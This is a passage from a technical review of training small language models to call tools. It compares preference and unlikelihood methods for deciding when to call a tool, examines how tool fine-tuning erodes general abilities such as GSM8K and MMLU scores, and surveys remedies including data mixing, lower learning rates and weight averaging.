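| Trained on the filtered mix, official decoder | 74.5 | 63.8 | 73.8% |

In the official scores, training added 74.5 points on non-live calls and took 26 points off irrelevance detection. When the untrained model is scored leniently, the gain is about 50 points and the loss about 14. So roughly a third of the apparent gain came from learning the expected format. The rest was real improvement, as the trained model answered more prompts with a call and made several calls where the untrained one wrote a single call or a loop.

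A developer can catch this by always checking irrelevance detection together with the share of necessary calls the model makes. If the test contains only prompts without a suitable tool, a model that declines everything looks the same as a model that cannot write a call.

### Training against bad actions

The filtered student called tools when it shouldn't have, so a natural remedy is to train it on examples of bad calls to make them less likely. Kovalenko and Redchych compared three ways to do this. Each training pair had a conversation up to some point, a good next turn and a bad one. The bad turns included calling the wrong tool, creating the same calendar event twice and skipping a confirmation.

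Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for each token of the bad turn that the student finds probable. For a token with probability $p$, the penalty is

$$-\log(1-p)$$

A bad token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.11, so the penalty shrinks as the student stops producing the token. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also pushes down the probability of the bad turn, but measures it relative to a frozen copy of the student, which keeps the push from growing without limit. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the student to favour the good turn over the bad one by a wider margin than the frozen copy does.

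Each method trained the filtered student for 300 more steps on the bad turns, the good turns and ordinary examples. A control student got 300 more steps of SFT without the bad turns, so any difference between it and the other students should come from training against bad actions.

| Further training | Irrelevance prompts declined (of 240) | Success on harder office tasks | Success in the shop | Unconfirmed irreversible calls in the shop |
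|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 186 | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood | 159 | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 |
| NPO | 140 | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 |
| DPO | 165 | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

All three methods reduced unconfirmed calls, and DPO nearly eliminated them. Otherwise they did worse than plain SFT. They also made the student more likely to call a tool on irrelevance prompts, a fault they might have fixed.

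The pairs explain much of this. About 13% of them contrast a good call with a templated refusal, to undo the damage from the unfiltered data. When trained with only these pairs, the student declined just 87 irrelevance prompts. No pair covered the opposite case, in which a tool looks suitable but the student should decline.

The other pairs caused most of the losses in the shop. One kind penalised the student for making several calls when one combined call would do. In the shop, success at adding several items to a cart fell from 96% to 30% with unlikelihood training, apparently because the student learned to avoid a sequence of calls that looked like the mistake. The student may also have had little left to learn from the bad turns, since in an earlier round SFT alone had already made each bad token about a thousand times less probable than in the original model.

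Unlikelihood training did about as badly against its own control when the team repeated it with a second random seed, so that result is fairly solid. NPO's results varied a lot between its two runs, and the team ran DPO only once.

Their earlier round also failed because the penalty covered the markers that close a call, which good calls need too. Students trained with NPO and DPO left 29% to 68% of their calls unclosed. A developer could easily miss this problem because the training loss had dropped to zero.

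### Preference training with the right contrast

In 2025, Ross and colleagues got a better result from preference training, with pairs that covered the decision whether to call a tool. They started with APIGen requests that need a tool and had a large model, Mixtral 8x22B, write two variants of each. One variant asks for something related that the tool cannot do. The other leaves out a required argument, such as the date in the forecast request, so the right response is to ask for it. The team estimated from a sample that 92% of the questions and 94% of the answers were good.

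Each training pair contrasts the right response, such as a refusal, with a wrong one, such as a call. To keep the student from becoming too cautious, half of the pairs teach accurate calls by contrasting a correct call with one that has missing or wrong arguments. The team trained the student on these pairs with reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a relative of DPO.

When2Call compares three training recipes. The first trains the student by SFT on existing tool data and general examples, the second adds When2Call's examples to that mixture, and the third follows the first recipe and then continues with RPO. The When2Call column gives the average F1 over the four response types.

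| Student and training | When2Call F1 | BFCL live calls | BFCL irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, ordinary SFT | 29.7 | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4 billion, SFT with When2Call examples | 48.1 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4 billion, ordinary SFT, then RPO | 51.0 | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8 billion, ordinary SFT | 31.9 | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8 billion, SFT with When2Call examples | 49.4 | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8 billion, ordinary SFT, then RPO | 52.4 | 62.5% | 78.1% |

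SFT with the new examples made the students better at deciding when to call a tool but lowered their scores on real calls by 5 to 6 points. RPO improved the decision further. It lowered the smaller student's score on real calls by 4 points and didn't lower the larger student's. Ross and colleagues tried pairing tools with unrelated questions at random, which takes less work than writing near misses, but this also made the 4-billion-parameter student too cautious about calling tools.

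The F1 scores probably understate RPO's advantage because they come from comparing the probabilities of four fixed answers, and training had changed how the students phrase a refusal. When another model classified the students' own replies to 300 prompts, the smaller student scored 64.3 after RPO and 48.6 after SFT, and the larger one scored 66.1 and 57.1.

This doesn't cleanly compare preference training with SFT, though, because the RPO students trained for an extra stage, on a different mix of data that included pairs about broken calls. Each recipe also has only one reported score, and the same model generated the training questions and the benchmark.

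The two teams' results are compatible. Kovalenko and Redchych's pairs mostly taught the student to avoid particular bad calls, and some taught it not to refuse. Ross and colleagues' pairs taught it to prefer refusing on a near miss and calling the tool when it fits. Both teams' students followed the contrasts in their data, whichever objective they trained with. A direct test would run SFT and a preference objective on the same near-miss examples. Kovalenko and Redchych propose this test but have not run it.

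### Answering without the tool

Every question in When2Call needs a tool, so it has no cases where the model should answer directly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, with tasks that range from adding 20 and 20 to arithmetic with numbers in the trillions. A model that calls a calculator for 20 + 20 gets the right answer but spends time and money on the call.

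In one study, the SFT examples depended on what each model could already do. Each model first tried 900 tasks without tools. For tasks it solved, the training target was its direct answer, and for tasks it failed, the target was a record of it using the tool. The models were then tested on 2,250 new tasks.

| Model | Accuracy before and after SFT | Total calls before and after SFT |
|---|---|---|
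| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% → 91.0% | 2,709 → 2,211 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% → 91.3% | 2,118 → 2,140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% → 81.7% | 3,708 → 3,777 |

All three models became more accurate, but only the smallest made fewer calls. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on more data of the same kind did not teach it to skip the tool. With 6,000 examples, it averaged 0.998 calls per task after full fine-tuning and 0.937 after LoRA, compared with 0.941 before fine-tuning.

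The models' internal states already contained information about whether a tool was needed. Sun and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on each model's state just before it replied, to predict whether the model would need the tool. Given one task that needed the tool and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The team then started each reply with a sentence based on the prediction, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This cut the 4-billion-parameter model's calls by 38%, while its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 88.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell much more, from 79.5% to 69.7%.

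SFT may have failed to reduce calls because the decision takes up only a few tokens of each training answer, and the loss weights every token equally. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the team notes that other training objectives might do better. Whether the extra calls matter depends on the tool. A developer may accept them for two more points of accuracy if the tool is a free calculator on the same device, but a paid search service could make the classifier worth adding.

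## How much general ability is lost, and why

Tool training can also damage abilities unrelated to tools. Some students show no measurable loss, while others lose almost their whole score on school arithmetic.

### How training on tool calls damages other abilities

A language model uses the same weights for nearly everything it does, so each training update on tool calls also slightly changes how it answers questions about other subjects, such as chemistry.

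In each update, the training software computes the loss on a few tool-call examples and then its gradient $g_{\text{tool}}$, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that loss fastest. It moves the weights a small step the opposite way, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{tool}}$$

Chemistry questions have a loss and a gradient of their own, $L_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$. For a small step, that loss changes by about

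$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{tool}}$$

The step improves the chemistry answers too if the two gradients point in similar directions, making their dot product positive, and worsens them if the gradients point in opposing directions. The data contain no chemistry, so the software never computes $g_{\text{old}}$, and nothing detects or corrects the harm.

In a toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, chemistry answers are right when $a = 1$ and tool calls are right when $a + b = 3$. The weights start at $a = 1$, $b = 0$. Training on calls alone, with the loss $(a + b - 3)^2$, moves both weights equally and stops at $a = 2$, $b = 1$. This makes the calls right but the chemistry wrong, although $a = 1$, $b = 2$ would have made both right. Including chemistry in the data would add the term $(a - 1)^2$ to the loss, and training would end at $a = 1$, $b =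 2$. A real model has billions of weights and probably many settings that work for both tasks, but a loss computed only on calls doesn't favor them over settings that work only for calls.

Narrow data should make this worse because its updates probably cancel each other less. After 400 updates of equal length, the weights would end up about 20 step lengths from where they started (the square root of 400) if the directions were unrelated, and 400 if they were all the same. Real training falls in between, and the steps shrink as the loss drops. Tool calls contain much the same text (a bracket, a name, a few arguments), so their updates probably point in more similar directions than those from a mixture of essays, sums and conversations. The experiments described below did not measure these directions, so this is only a possible explanation.

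In *Agent-FLAN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on ToolBench records written in a fixed template and found that it learned the template faster than the content. The loss on the template fell to 0.04 while the loss on the content was still 0.54.

### Overwritten or no longer activated

A student model that fails a chemistry question after tool training may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but the question no longer activates it. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* that most forgetting is a failure of activation.

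The argument uses function vectors, which are compact representations of the task a model is doing. To find one, researchers give the model several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and record the average output of each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). They then shuffle the answers in the examples so that the model fails, and insert the recorded average output of one head at a time to see how much it helps the model recover the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads that help most.

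Write $z$ for the task that the model treats a prompt $x$ as belonging to. The probability of an answer $y$ is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

Tool training can damage a model's ability to recognise a type of task or its ability to solve it. Suppose a model treats 95% of word problems as arithmetic and solves 80% of those, for a score of 76%. If it scores 16% after tool training, it may now treat only 20% of the problems as arithmetic and still solve 80% of those, or it may still treat 95% as arithmetic but solve only about 17% of those.

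Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on sequences of language tasks without tool calls. After each task they tested abilities that the training did not cover. Adding a function vector taken from the original model raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely ending to an everyday scene, by an average of 7.3 points. Subtracting the vector of the newest task raised one fine-tuned model's score from 39.5 to 49.1. Some abilities also recovered without either change. One model's score on counting objects fell to 67% of its original value after the second task but stood at 122% two tasks later, which suggests that training had not erased the ability.

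The interventions restored only part of what the models had lost. The weakest of the four scored 57.9 on HellaSwag before fine-tuning, so a score of 49.1 is still much lower. The team also tried each added vector at five different layers and reported the best result, which makes the method look more effective.

Another of their results fits both accounts. After training on classification tasks, Llama 2 7B's HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples in the prompt, and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five worked examples. Examples might be expected to help if the ability had only become harder to activate, but the team's explanation is that the model had learned to treat any set of examples as a cue for the newest task. Fine-tuning may equally have damaged the ability to learn from examples.

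A developer could separate the two accounts with a reminder that leaves the weights alone, such as an instruction to answer in words without calling a tool. If the score recovers, the ability was still there. If it doesn't, the reminder may have been too weak. Brief retraining is a stronger test. The developer trains the student on a few dozen chemistry questions and then tests it on geography. Chemistry questions don't teach geography, so if the geography score recovers too, the student never lost those facts.

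None of the tool-calling experiments below included such a test, so they show how far scores fell but not which of the two kinds of damage caused the drop.

### Ten Android functions

The clearest numbers on tool calls come from an experiment with old, very small models. In *Alopex*, Ran, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained four models with about 2 billion parameters or fewer to call ten Android functions, such as taking a photo. A program, not a language model, wrote the examples. It joined an opening ("How can I"), an action ("grab a picture") and some details ("using the back camera", "at a high resolution"), and used a lookup table to turn the details into arguments. The program wrote 1,000 examples for each function, and the team kept most of them for testing.

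The team trained all the weights, without LoRA, and compared two layouts. In the description-last layout, the prompt contains only the request, and the student writes the call followed by the function's description, so it has to memorise all ten functions. In the description-first layout, the prompt lists the ten descriptions and the student writes only the call. The team also trained students on each layout with an equal number of passages from an open collection of textbooks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

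| Student and test | Untrained | Description last | Description last, with textbooks | Description first | Description first, with textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, GSM8K | 33.7 | 3.5 | 32.8 | 27.9 | 30.5 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, MMLU | 47.1 | 36.9 | 46.9 | 44.7 | 46.2 |
| Gemma 2B, GSM8K | 18.1 | 1.3 | 12.4 | 3.3 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2B, MMLU | 41.7 | 29.9 | 36.0 | 28.9 | 36.1 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B, GSM8K | 17.7 | 0.1 | 12.2 | 2.1 | 12.1 |
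| StableLM 2 1.6B, MMLU | 39.2 | 26.0 | 36.6 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| Fox-1-1.6B, GSM8K | 36.5 | 28.6 | 33.7 | 32.5 | 28.5 |
| Fox-1-1.6B, MMLU | 43.0 | 42.0 | 40.9 | 41.9 | 40.7 |

Every student model trained without textbooks got about 99% of tool calls right on new requests built by the same rules as its training data, so a developer who tested only the calls would have seen no problem. But StableLM went from solving more than 200 of the roughly 1,300 GSM8K problems to solving one.

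A score that close to zero suggests that the student was answering word problems with something else, perhaps a tool call, instead of attempting the arithmetic. It would then fail even if it could still do the arithmetic. MMLU gives a partial check, because the software that Ran and colleagues used normally scores it by comparing the probabilities of the four options, so the student writes nothing. StableLM's MMLU score still fell to 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a habit of writing calls can't be the whole explanation.

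Qwen lost 30 points on GSM8K with the description last, but only 6 with it first. With the description last, much of the text that counts towards the training loss is one of ten fixed descriptions, repeated across examples. That fits the idea that repetitive data do more harm. Gemma lost about the same amount with either layout, though, so putting the description first isn't a dependable safeguard.

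Adding textbooks prevented almost all of Qwen's loss in the description-last layout and about two thirds of Gemma's and StableLM's loss on GSM8K. It reduced accuracy on the task itself only slightly. Call accuracy stayed at 98% or better on requests built by the rules. On requests phrased in ways the rules did not cover, Qwen's accuracy with the description last fell from 97.1% to 92.9%, while most other students' accuracy changed by two points or less.

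By contrast, Fox's MMLU score barely moved when it trained on calls alone, and its GSM8K score fell by 4 to 8 points. Adding textbooks raised the GSM8K score in the description-last layout and lowered it from 32.5% to 28.5% in the other. The team calls Fox more robust but doesn't explain why. Most of the team worked for TensorOpera, the company that made Fox. For each model, the team ran ten experiments, with learning rates that differed by a factor of up to 25, and reported the best results. A four-point difference between two of Fox's scores may therefore be due more to the settings than to the textbooks.

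Rules generated the training data, so the losses cannot be due to a language model having written it. The same comparison showed similar damage in Octopus-v2, which a different team had fine-tuned from Gemma 2B on examples from a language model. Octopus-v2 scored 25.7% on MMLU and 0.2% on GSM8K, while Gemma trained on the rule-generated examples in a similar layout scored 29.9% and 1.3%, though the two teams' settings differed. Replacing the teacher's examples with handwritten ones is therefore unlikely to prevent forgetting by itself.

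Narrow data is the most likely cause, although the experiment doesn't isolate it. Some of the learning rates were high enough to damage the model with almost any data. A cleaner test would fix the learning rate, the number of updates and the length of the answers, and vary only the number and variety of functions.

### Newer and larger students

Varied tool data can raise some general scores while lowering others. When Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on different tool datasets, the datasets lowered scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which both depend on stored knowledge. Most of them raised scores on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions). The team's own dataset gave the best score of any dataset on all five tests.

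GSM8K scores rose in this study but collapsed in the Android one, probably largely because the training answers differed. An Android answer is a single short call, while many of the newer examples take several steps and end in a reply to the user, so the student also practises working through a problem. The starting model matters too. Qwen3-8B-Base had no instruction tuning, and almost any examples of orderly answers can help such a model on a reasoning test. A student that already follows instructions has less to gain.

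Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version, and the loss there was in tool use itself. Qwen3-8B completed 37.0% of BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks before training and 4.0% after training on 7,000 ToolACE examples, most of which have a single turn. After training on the same number of the team's own examples, its score was still 37.0%. These figures need some caution because several rows of results for the instruction-tuned 8B model are identical to the rows for the base model, which may be a copying mistake. The ToolACE row is not an exact copy. If it is right, training on short examples can make a student forget how to carry on a longer tool conversation.

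The largest recent losses come from students that had to memorise their tools. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues, 2026) trained two models to plan calls to 23 industrial maintenance tools from the request alone, leaving the tool schemas out of the prompt to save about 2,200 tokens per request. The training data was 1,741 examples based on a larger model's output. QLoRA is LoRA on top of a frozen model stored at lower numerical precision. The students planned better than a model that had the schemas in its prompt but had not been fine-tuned.

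The team then asked each model 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Qwen3-4B fell from 75 correct answers to 46, and Gemma 4 E4B from 84 to 67. Gemma got 21 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before and gained 4. A split this uneven would arise by chance about once in 1,100 trials by the McNemar test, so the loss is real for this training run. The detailed scores are much weaker evidence because they rest on few questions. For example, Qwen's fall on logic from 75% to 25% is a change from six correct answers to two.

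Why Qwen lost more is unclear. Shemla and colleagues suggest that training changed more of it, because LoRA at rank 32 trains a number of parameters equal to 1.62% of Qwen's total and, by their count, 0.63% of Gemma's. But their range for Gemma, from 0.32% at rank 8 to 2.51% at rank 64, implies about 1.3% at rank 32. They warn that differences in architecture and earlier training prevent any causal conclusion. Gemma answered 69 of 100 questions correctly after training at rank 8 and 67 after training at rank 32, a difference too small to show that a smaller rank protects general ability.

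Fine-tuning on narrow data with QLoRA does not always reduce general ability this much. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write programs in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. The model lost 2.6 points on MMLU, 1.5 on GSM8K (three problems out of 200) and 0.6 on a coding test (one problem out of 164). Writing FORM programs is a different task from tool calling, but it is just as specialised.

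Two studies found almost no loss, under conditions that make a loss unlikely. In *NINJA*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-Coder-30B to find the code responsible for a software fault, using tools that search and read files. Each model learned one of two roles from 462 or 275 records of successful runs by Claude Haiku 4.5. On six tests of mathematics and science, Qwen3-14B averaged 85.3 before this training and 85.1 or 85.5 after it, depending on the role. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 58.0 to 60.6 or 60.2. Scores changed little after further training with reinforcement learning. The team did not test general knowledge outside science and mathematics, where Shi and colleagues found losses.

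In the other study, Chen and colleagues mixed tool data with ordinary conversations in equal parts. Their Llama 2 students, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, scored between 0.3 points lower and 1.1 points higher on MMLU, GSM8K and a coding test than students trained on the conversations alone. Adding tool data therefore caused little or no loss of general ability. The team did not report the models' scores before fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show whether training on the mixture as a whole lowered them.

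### Why stopping early gives no free gain

In these experiments, the most heavily trained students tended to forget the most. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) measured this relationship directly, though without tool data. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256, for up to 260 updates. One set of runs used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions answered by GPT models, and another used 100 recent news articles.

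To measure forgetting, Kalajdzievski had the original model predict each next token of some encyclopaedia text and computed the fine-tuned model's loss on those predictions. The more the fine-tuned model departs from the original, the higher this forgetting loss $L_f$. It turned out to be close to a straight-line function of the loss on the new data, $L_{ft}$, whatever the rank:

$$L_f \approx -c\,L_{ft} + s$$

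For OpenOrca, $c$ was about 1.73, so each 0.1 reduction in the training task's loss came with about 0.17 more forgetting. For the news articles, $c$ was about 1.06. The line accounted for about 95% of the variation in forgetting with OpenOrca and 97% with the news articles.

Forgetting also depends on the number of parameters trained, $P$, and the number of updates, $N$:

$$L_f(P, N) \approx s' - c'\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

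All the constants are positive. Training more parameters or making more updates shrinks the bracketed term and raises forgetting towards a ceiling. Each further update adds less forgetting than the one before.

Stopping early reduces forgetting, but according to these results it also reduces learning, with the usual trade-off between the two. A run that stops at update 100 and a lower-rank run that reaches the same loss at update 200 should have forgotten about the same amount. To reduce forgetting at a given loss, a developer needs to change something else, such as the training data. The student trained on news articles got clearly worse at ARC-Challenge questions, while the one trained on OpenOrca, which contains worked reasoning, lost about two points.

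The law concerns loss, but developers mostly care whether calls are correct, and late in training the loss can keep falling without making more calls correct. If the student already gives the correct token a probability of 0.90, raising it to 0.999 cuts the loss on that token from 0.105 to 0.001 but doesn't change the call. If the law holds for tool data, these last updates still add to forgetting. Stopping when accuracy on new requests levels off would then avoid some forgetting without reducing accuracy, though it can't improve the trade-off between accuracy and forgetting before that point.

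The law is limited because it comes from one model and because its measure counts every departure from the original model's predictions, including harmless ones. However, ordinary test scores can hide real changes. One student trained on OpenOrca scored 52.0% on ARC-Challenge, close to the original model's 54.1%, but the two models gave the same answer to only 67.2% of the questions.

Other studies have compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at similar levels of learning. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 168 new MMLU answers with either method, and lost 176 old ones with LoRA and 188 with full fine-tuning. On medical questions, LoRA lost slightly more. LoRA did worse by a wider margin in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), where a model learned clinical guidelines. The model's average on five other tests fell from 68.8% to 66.9% with full fine-tuning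 and to 62.8% with LoRA, although LoRA had learned slightly less. The number of trainable parameters is therefore a poor predictor of how much different methods forget.

### Which conditions predict a large loss

The experiments on tool data differ in several ways. The last column of the table shows the change in score after supervised fine-tuning.

| Experiment | Student size | General text in the training data | Learning rate | Change on general tests |
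|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran and colleagues, calls only | About 2 billion or less | None | 0.00002 to 0.0005 | GSM8K down 4 to 30 points |
| Shemla and colleagues | About 4 billion active | None | 0.0002 (QLoRA) | Down 15 to 29 points |
| Shi and colleagues, base model | 8 billion | None | 0.00002 | Knowledge down, reasoning mostly up |
| Chen and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | Half | 0.00002 | Down 0.3 to up 1.1, against general data alone |
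| Fang and colleagues | 14 and 30 billion | None | 0.000005 | Down 0.2 to up 2.6 |

LoRA normally uses higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, so the QLoRA figure is not directly comparable with the others. The amount of training also differed. Judging by their batch size, Fang and colleagues made fewer than 30 updates for each role, while Shemla and colleagues made 436.

The large losses came from experiments with a few fixed tools, short and repetitive answers, no general text, and fairly heavy training. They were usually largest when the student also had to memorise the tools. Because these conditions appeared together, it is unclear from these results how much each contributes. The evidence is strongest for the lack of general text, because Ran and colleagues added general text while keeping the tool data the same, and this helped three of their four students substantially. The starting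 model matters too. Fox and Qwen1.5 are nearly the same size and were trained on the same calls, but when the description came last, Fox lost 8 points on GSM8K and Qwen lost 30.

The smallest students in the table lost the most general ability, but their size may not be the reason. The larger students also trained more lightly or had general text in their data, and the few comparisons that hold the data fixed give conflicting results.

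Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and 13B on the same three sequences of tasks. The 7B model's average score on general tests fell by 3.4 to 4.5 points after every sequence. The 13B model's average rose by 2.4 and 4.7 points on two sequences and fell by 5.1 on the third. The larger model did better overall, but size was not the main influence. Llama 3 8B, which is newer and started with higher scores, lost 5 to 11 points on the same sequences, more than Llama 2 7B.

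Chen and colleagues found no trend in forgetting between 7 and 70 billion parameters, but models of every size forgot so little that there was little room for one. Kalajdzievski cites an earlier study in which larger models forgot more, and attributes this to their reaching a lower loss on the new data. On that view, a small student that learns the tool data less well should also forget less.

The strongest sign that size affects how much a student loses is that Kovalenko and Redchych's smaller Qwen3 student lost far more of its ability to decline unsuitable tools than their larger one did. The comparison covers only two models, with one main run each, and measures a different ability from the tests above.

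The evidence therefore does not show that small size causes a large loss of general ability. Testing this would require training several sizes of one model family on the same tool data, stopping each at the same loss on new requests, and repeating the runs with different seeds. An equal drop in score still matters more for a small student because it starts lower. A student that falls from 18% to 8% on GSM8K loses more than half of the problems it could solve, while one that falls from 92% to 82% still solves most of them.

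## Limiting the loss: mixed data, smaller updates and rewritten targets

If tool training damages a student's general ability, a developer can add other data, make smaller updates, or change the target answers and how the loss counts them. Adding general data is the natural first step because it is simple and prevented most of the damage to several of the Android students that Ran and colleagues trained.

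### Mixing in general data

In the strict sense, replay means mixing examples from the model's earlier training into the new data. Few developers have the original data of an open model, so they substitute conversations, textbooks or worked problems. The training then reduces a weighted sum of two losses, where $q$ is the weight of the tool data:

$$L(\theta) = q\,L_{\text{tool}}(\theta) + (1-q)\,L_{\text{general}}(\theta)$$

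The second term does what the chemistry term did in the two-weight toy model, and steers the training towards settings that work for both.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the weight in *AgentTuning*. They collected 1,866 filtered records of GPT models, mostly GPT-4, working through six kinds of task, such as shopping on a website or querying a database. They mixed these with ordinary conversations between people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and trained Llama 2 7B Chat with $q$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On six other kinds of task not covered in training, $q = 0.2$ gave the best results. Training on the agent records alone did worse on those tasks than training on a mixture, so the general data helped the new skill too.

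The team chose 0.2 based on results on the unseen tasks, so their later scores on those tasks are slightly inflated. They also compared values only on the smallest of their three models, and chose among them by success on agent tasks, not by how much knowledge the model retained. Ran and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both got good results with equal mixtures, so 0.2 is a reasonable starting point but not a rule.

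Developers also need to check whether the share is measured in examples or in target tokens. Suppose a mixture has 2,000 tool records with 30 target tokens each and 8,000 conversations with 300 each. Tool records are 20% of the examples but only 60,000 of the 2.46 million target tokens, or 2.4%. If the software averages the loss over all tokens, $q$ is 0.024. To get 0.2, the developer has to average the loss of each dataset separately and then weight the tool average by 0.2 and the conversation average by 0.8.

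The main drawback of mixing in general data is longer training. For 6,000 tool records to make up 20% of the examples, the mix needs 24,000 general ones. A developer also has to run several trainings to find a good share. *HBO* describes a method that avoids a fixed share. During fine-tuning, the model adjusts how much it samples from each dataset and from the parts within it. The method is for mixed data in general, not tool data in particular.

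The general data should cover the abilities that the student is likely to lose. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on ToolAlpaca, a collection of simulated tool use. After ordinary SFT, MMLU scores fell by only 0.5 to 2.4 points, but IFEval scores fell by 7.7 to 13.1. Examples of prompts with precise instructions therefore seem a better remedy than textbooks, although the team did not test replay.

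### A lower learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, compared most of the other remedies under the same conditions, on tasks without tools. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B on MedCalc, which has about 10,100 training examples. Each example gives a patient note and asks for a clinical score, and the target includes worked reasoning. They measured general ability as the average score on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval (164 programming problems).

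The table gives average scores over the three models at two learning rates. The following pages explain the methods below the first row, except FLOW, which sets a fixed weight for each training example before training starts.

| Method | MedCalc, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000001 | MedCalc, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
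| L2 penalty | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Averaging with the original model | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

The learning rate mattered more than the choice of method. With plain SFT, the higher rate raised the MedCalc score by 2.4 points but lowered general ability by 31 points. At the lower rate, plain SFT kept more general ability than any remedy did at the higher rate.

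One plausible reason is that each update has a useful part, which points in much the same direction every time, and a random part, which depends on the examples in the batch. If each part is one unit long, 400 updates add up to 400 useful units and, as in the earlier example of unrelated directions, about 20 random ones. With steps a fifth as long, the student needs 2,000 updates to cover the same 400 units, but the random parts add up to only about 9 (0.2 × √2,000). The random movement doesn't help the student learn the new task and can disturb old abilities.

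Lin and colleagues derive a limit with a similar form. If fine-tuning improves the new task by a fixed amount $\Delta$, then under their assumptions

$$\text{forgetting} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ measures the size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Take invented values of $k_1 = 0.5$, $k_2 = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.4$. The limit is 0.28 for $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.216 for $\lambda = 0.1$, and it never drops below 0.2. Smaller steps reduce the second term but leave the first alone. Since this is an upper limit, actual forgetting could be much lower.

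This result does not necessarily contradict Kalajdzievski, who found that forgetting depended almost entirely on the loss reached on the new data. Kalajdzievski varied the LoRA rank and the number of updates, not the learning rate. The MedCalc comparison also matches models roughly by accuracy, and models with the same accuracy can have quite different losses.

The largest safe step depends on the target answers. The team also trained on ESCI, a dataset of 49,000 pairs of a shopping query and a product, each to be labelled as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. The higher rate worked about as well as the lower one when the target was the label alone, but not when it included reasoning. According to the team's analysis, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of tokens per answer that the model finds improbable. An answer with 4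 such tokens would allow steps twice as large as one with 16.

Bare tool calls are short, so training on them might tolerate larger steps than training on calls with reasoning, but that doesn't make every learning rate safe. Ran and colleagues trained students on short calls at rates 4 to 100 times the higher rate here, and some students lost nearly all their arithmetic ability.

Specific learning rates don't transfer between projects. Zhu and colleagues trained their two smaller models at 0.00005, ten times the higher rate in the table, and the models lost about 5 points on average over five general tests. They used different data, and their tests were mostly multiple-choice, which may hide damage to longer answers. A developer should therefore try several rates, each about a third of the previous one, and compare tool accuracy with general scores at each rate.

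### Staying close to the original weights

An L2 penalty adds a cost for moving away from the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{tool}}(\theta) + \mu\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

In the toy model, training on calls alone ended at $a = 2$, $b = 1$. With $\mu = 1$, training ends at about $a = 1.67$, $b = 0.67$. The chemistry error shrinks from 1 to 0.67, but the calls are now also wrong by 0.67. The penalty never leads to $a = 1$, $b = 2$, which serves both tasks, because it doesn't take into account which weight chemistry uses. Replay adds that information to training.

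Model averaging does something similar after training by combining the two sets of weights as $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the toy model has $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$, a different point on the same line. Averaging needs no extra training, so trying ten values of $\alpha$ takes only as long as testing them.

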